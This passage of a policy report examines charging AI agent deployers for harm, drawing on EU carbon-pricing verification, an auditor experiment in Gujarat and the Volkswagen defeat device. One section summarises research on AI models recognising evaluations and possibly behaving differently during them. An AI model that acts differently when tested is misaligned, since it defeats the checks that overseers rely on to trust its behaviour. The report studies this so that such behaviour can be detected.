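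Charging deployers for harm should therefore prevent most leakage among established businesses, which have offices, customers and assets that a court can reach. High leakage is more plausible under a token tax or a charge on domestic developers, which businesses can avoid by moving only their software. No domestic charge will do much about a fraudster abroad who runs a downloaded model, and that probably includes a charge on developers.

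Cooperation between governments would leave fewer ways to avoid the charge. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so if both countries adopted a charge, it would cover a much larger share of AI than the EU's carbon price does of global emissions. It would give developers of downloadable models a reason to make their next release safer, but it would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

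## Checking that the price has changed conduct

A charge on incidents also rewards firms for hiding them, so a regulator who sees reported harm fall has to check the reports before attributing the drop to the charge.

### How the EU checks reported emissions

The EU ETS checks emissions with the aim that "a tonne emitted is a tonne reported" (European Commission, 2022). The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* describes the yearly cycle. Before the year starts, a national authority approves each plant's monitoring plan, which sets out how the plant will measure its emissions. After the year ends, the plant writes a report, has an accredited verifier check it and submits it by 31 March. By 30 September the plant must surrender an allowance for each tonne it emitted.

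A plant that falls short automatically incurs a penalty of €100 per missing tonne, which rises each year with inflation, and the authorities publish its name. The plant still owes the missing allowances, so paying the penalty is never cheaper than buying them. In March 2026, Ireland's EPA demanded payment from an aircraft operator that had surrendered too few allowances for 2024 (*Alliance Flight Support Limited*, 2026).

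The system covered 8,704 power stations and factories in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025). Most countries checked every report for completeness, but Sweden analysed only 5% in detail, Germany 27% and France 30%. Across all countries, authorities rejected 37 verified reports, penalised 31 plant operators for missing allowances and suspended one verifier.

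Such low numbers could mean that the reports are accurate or that the checks are weak. There is some independent evidence that the reports are accurate. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) calculated French plants' emissions from a separate government survey of the fuel they used. These estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the emissions reported to the EU ETS. This makes widespread invention unlikely, although the correlation would not reveal under-reporting by the same proportion everywhere, and the plants supplied both sets of figures.

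A regulator of AI agents could copy most of this cycle. The monitoring plan would list which actions a firm logs, how long it keeps the logs and how it searches them for harm. Verification would be harder. A verifier can check a plant's reported carbon dioxide against its fuel bills, because the emissions follow from the fuel burned, but an agent's break-ins don't appear on any bill. The verifier would instead have to search a random sample of logs and compare the results with complaints from outsiders.

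### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Plants in the EU ETS hire their own verifiers, so a verifier who finds too many problems may lose customers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they chose and paid. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors had apparently not taken the measurements.

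The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of them chosen at random for a new system that ran for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

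Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their exhaust. Repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and not from hiring more honest auditors.

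Plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when their readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so plants slightly above them risked much less from a truthful report.

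Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. Some false reporting continued. Of the auditors' particulate readings, 39% still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of repeat readings.

A government could assign evaluators to AI companies in the same way and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. But few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, and an evaluator that hopes for other work from a developer might still be lenient. Repeating a fifth of the checks would help expose such leniency.

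### When a product can recognise the test

Even an honest auditor will get the wrong answer if a product behaves differently during a test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that turned their emission controls fully on only during official tests, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software could recognise a test because the procedure was fixed. It used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the official notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

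The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every car sold in the United States needs a certificate that its model meets emissions standards. Volkswagen's cars passed in the laboratory. In 2017 the company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. If the government had charged for nitrogen oxides according to the laboratory results, Volkswagen would have paid for as little as a fortieth of the pollution and gained nothing by reducing the rest. Basing the charge on exhaust measured on the road would have avoided this problem.

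Many AI models can already recognise tests without being programmed to do so. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test records and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model did best. But models rarely mention that they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish tests from real conversations using the internal activity of six models, but at least 94% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model could tell the difference.

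A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier research in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. However, Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

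Some developers and officials now check how realistic their tests are by comparing them with records of real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in conversations with customers. The rates were similar for all but one kind of test, although the report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) makes a similar comparison with records of the institute's own use of an AI coding agent.

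Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI checked whether tests predict what a model does after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They counted again in real use after release. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed substantially, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts.

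Predicting the size of the rate was harder. Most forecasts were within two to five times the true figure, and for the latest model, assuming no change did about as well overall. The worst forecast for that model put one kind of cheating at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the true rate was 35.2. An insurance premium based on that forecast would have covered about 5% of the harm. Most of the study concerned chatbot conversations, which are easier to replay than an agent's work on live websites. A regulator could use tests like these to choose which models to inspect more closely, but a charge should be based on harm in real use wherever someone can measure it.

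### Comparing charged firms with uncharged ones

Accurate reports can show that harm fell, but not why. Suppose incidents at firms that pay a charge fall from 100 to 60 per million tasks. Some of that drop might have happened anyway because newer models are safer. If incidents at similar firms that don't pay fall from 100 to 80, the charge accounts for only 20 of the 40. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the charge, incidents would have fallen equally in both groups.

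Colmer and colleagues applied it to French manufacturers from 1996 to 2012. The EU ETS covers sites that can burn fuel at a rate of 20 megawatts or more, so a firm with one 25-megawatt site and one 5-megawatt site has to take part, while a firm with two 15-megawatt sites does not. The researchers matched 149 participating firms with others in the same industry that had been similar in 2000, before the EU's plans were widely known.

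Relative to their matches, the participating firms cut emissions by 14% in 2005–2007 and by 16% in 2008–2012. That is about twice the average effect of the EU ETS in the meta-analysis described earlier. The researchers found no loss of output or jobs, and no sign that firms had replaced their own production with imports. Firms seem to have invested in cleaner equipment instead.

Emissions in the two groups moved together before 2005, which supports the comparison. But the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 25% for the first period. In 2000, the participating firms also emitted about two and a half times as much as their matches, so anything else that affected heavy emitters after 2005 could explain part of the difference.

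A study of AI agents could use a similar threshold. If a charge applied only to deployers whose agents ran more than 10 million tasks a month, researchers could compare firms slightly above and slightly below that level. They would need records from both groups starting well before the charge. They would also need a measure of harm that doesn't come from the firms' own reports, since only the charged firms would have a new reason to hide incidents. The French researchers could use the fuel survey because it covered both groups, and for agents, inspectors could search random samples of logs from both groups.

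The study would have to be large. With a million tasks in each group before and after the charge, the 20 incidents in the example could easily be due to chance. With 4 million, the effect would be about twice its standard error, the usual minimum for a convincing result. If incidents come in clusters, the study would need even more tasks.

Leakage can make a charge look more effective than it is. If charged firms pass on work that causes 10 incidents a month to uncharged firms, their total falls by 10 and the uncharged firms' total rises by 10. Comparing the two groups would then suggest that the charge prevented 20 incidents a month, when it prevented none.

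Shared models cause the opposite error. If the charge leads a developer to train a safer model, uncharged deployers that use the same model will improve too, and the comparison will understate the charge's effect. The method therefore suits safeguards that deployers control, such as permissions and monitoring. There are too few leading developers to form a good comparison group, so a study of training would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether model safety improved faster after the charge began.

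### The effective priced share

A regulator can also calculate how strong an incentive firms face. Suppose courts value harm at 80% of its true level, half of all harm leads to a charge, and victims can collect 90% of what courts award. The effective priced share is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.36, so firms pay for little more than a third of the harm even though none of the three figures looks disastrous by itself.

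By the squared rule, this share secures 59% of the gain from full pricing. It secures none of the gain from a safeguard that firms adopt only when the share reaches 0.6, such as the sealed network in the earlier example. Charges would have to rise by two-thirds for firms to adopt that safeguard. Securing 90% of the gain from full pricing requires a share of 0.68, which would take either charges 1.9 times as high or a rise in the detection rate from 50% to 95%.

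The larger charges will work less well if some firms can't pay them. If the collectable part fell from 90% to 80%, charges 1.9 times as high would give a share of 0.61 and secure 85% of the gain.

An average detection rate can also hide large differences between types of harm. In the next table, fully pricing break-ins would bring the same gain as fully pricing privacy leaks, but courts charge for 90% of the break-ins and only 10% of the leaks.

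| Harm | Priced share now | Gain secured now | Priced share with charges 1.9 times as high | Gain secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both detected at 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.68 | 90% |
| Break-ins, detected at 90% | 0.65 | 88% | 1.23 | 95% |
| Privacy leaks, detected at 10% | 0.07 | 14% | 0.14 | 25% |
| Break-ins and leaks together | – | 51% | – | 60% |

The average detection rate is 50% in both cases, but the higher charges achieve only 60% of the gain when detection is uneven, because they are too high for break-ins and still far too low for leaks. The regulator would do better to raise the charge for leaks alone, or to detect more leaks.

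The detection rate is usually the hardest of the three figures to estimate. Repeat inspections can help. In Gujarat, they showed that auditors had caught at most around one particulate violation in eight. A regulator could similarly search a random sample of logs for incidents and check how many had already led to a charge. It could also compare total payments with estimated harm. A firm whose agents do $10 million of harm a year should be paying about $3.6 million if its priced share is 0.36.

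### Warning signs

A full evaluation may take years. Some problems show up sooner.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents fall, but complaints from outsiders don't | Firms are hiding incidents or no longer looking for them | A random sample of logs |
| Firms spend more on legal defence and less on safeguards | Fighting claims is cheaper than preventing harm | How many valid claims end without payment |
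| Activity moves to products that the charge doesn't cover | The charge base is too narrow | Total activity, including uncharged products |
| Careful and careless firms pay the same premiums | Insurers can't observe care, or set premiums by revenue | What information insurers use |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Complaints may stay high because publicity about a new law encourages victims to come forward, and legal spending often rises until courts have settled what the law means. Legal spending is more worrying if it stays high. Suppose a firm expects $10 million in claims. Spending $1 million on lawyers would cut that by $3 million, while spending the same amount on safeguards would cut it by $2 million. The firm hires the lawyers, and outsiders suffer as much harm as before.

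### How often to revise the price

A charge per incident partly adjusts itself, because a firm whose agents become more dangerous pays more often. The amount per incident needs to change only if the cost of an incident or the ease of detecting it changes. A charge per task, or an insurance premium, depends on an estimate of risk that can soon become outdated. OpenAI released the four models in the study by Williams and colleagues between August 2025 and March 2026, so an annual premium could have been set before several of them were released.

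Suppose a charge per task starts at the full harm, and the harm per task then doubles or halves over a year.

| Time since the last revision | Share of the gain secured if harm is doubling | If harm is halving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 97% | 96% |
| 6 months | 91% | 83% |
| 12 months | 75% | 0% |

Revising the charge every six months would keep most of the gain even with changes this fast. Quarterly revisions would add a little more, but three months may be too short to collect reliable data on rare incidents. Yearly revision is probably too slow, especially if models are becoming safer, because the old charge is then too high. It would be enough if harm per task changed by only about 20% a year.

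Frequent, unpredictable price changes can discourage firms from investing in safeguards. The early EU ETS may be an example. In April 2006 the allowance price fell by half when data showed that companies had more allowances than they needed. Colmer and colleagues found that the cuts in French firms' emissions shrank slightly that year. They suggest, but could not prove, that uncertainty led some firms to postpone investments.

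A regulator can keep a changing price predictable by publishing the formula in advance and changing only the data that go into it. The EU's penalty for missing allowances already follows inflation in this way. Its market stability reserve, which holds back allowances when too many are in circulation, also follows published rules. The law sets dates for reviewing the rules, and one review led to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) in July. But the Commission can also propose changes outside these reviews, as it did in April with a separate amendment to the reserve.

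For AI agents, a government could update the charge every January and July from the latest inspections, announce each new rate three months ahead, and review the formula every three years. The update should use industry-wide data, because a firm would have another reason to hide incidents if its own reports determined its future rate.

The government could also limit each change to 25%. If harm per task doubled in a year, two such increases would bring the charge to 78% of the harm, which would still secure 95% of the gain. If harm doubled again the next year, the charge would fall to 61% of the harm and secure 85% of the gain. The law should therefore allow an exception for a sudden jump in risk, such as a new model that can break into systems its predecessors couldn't, and should state in advance when the exception applies.
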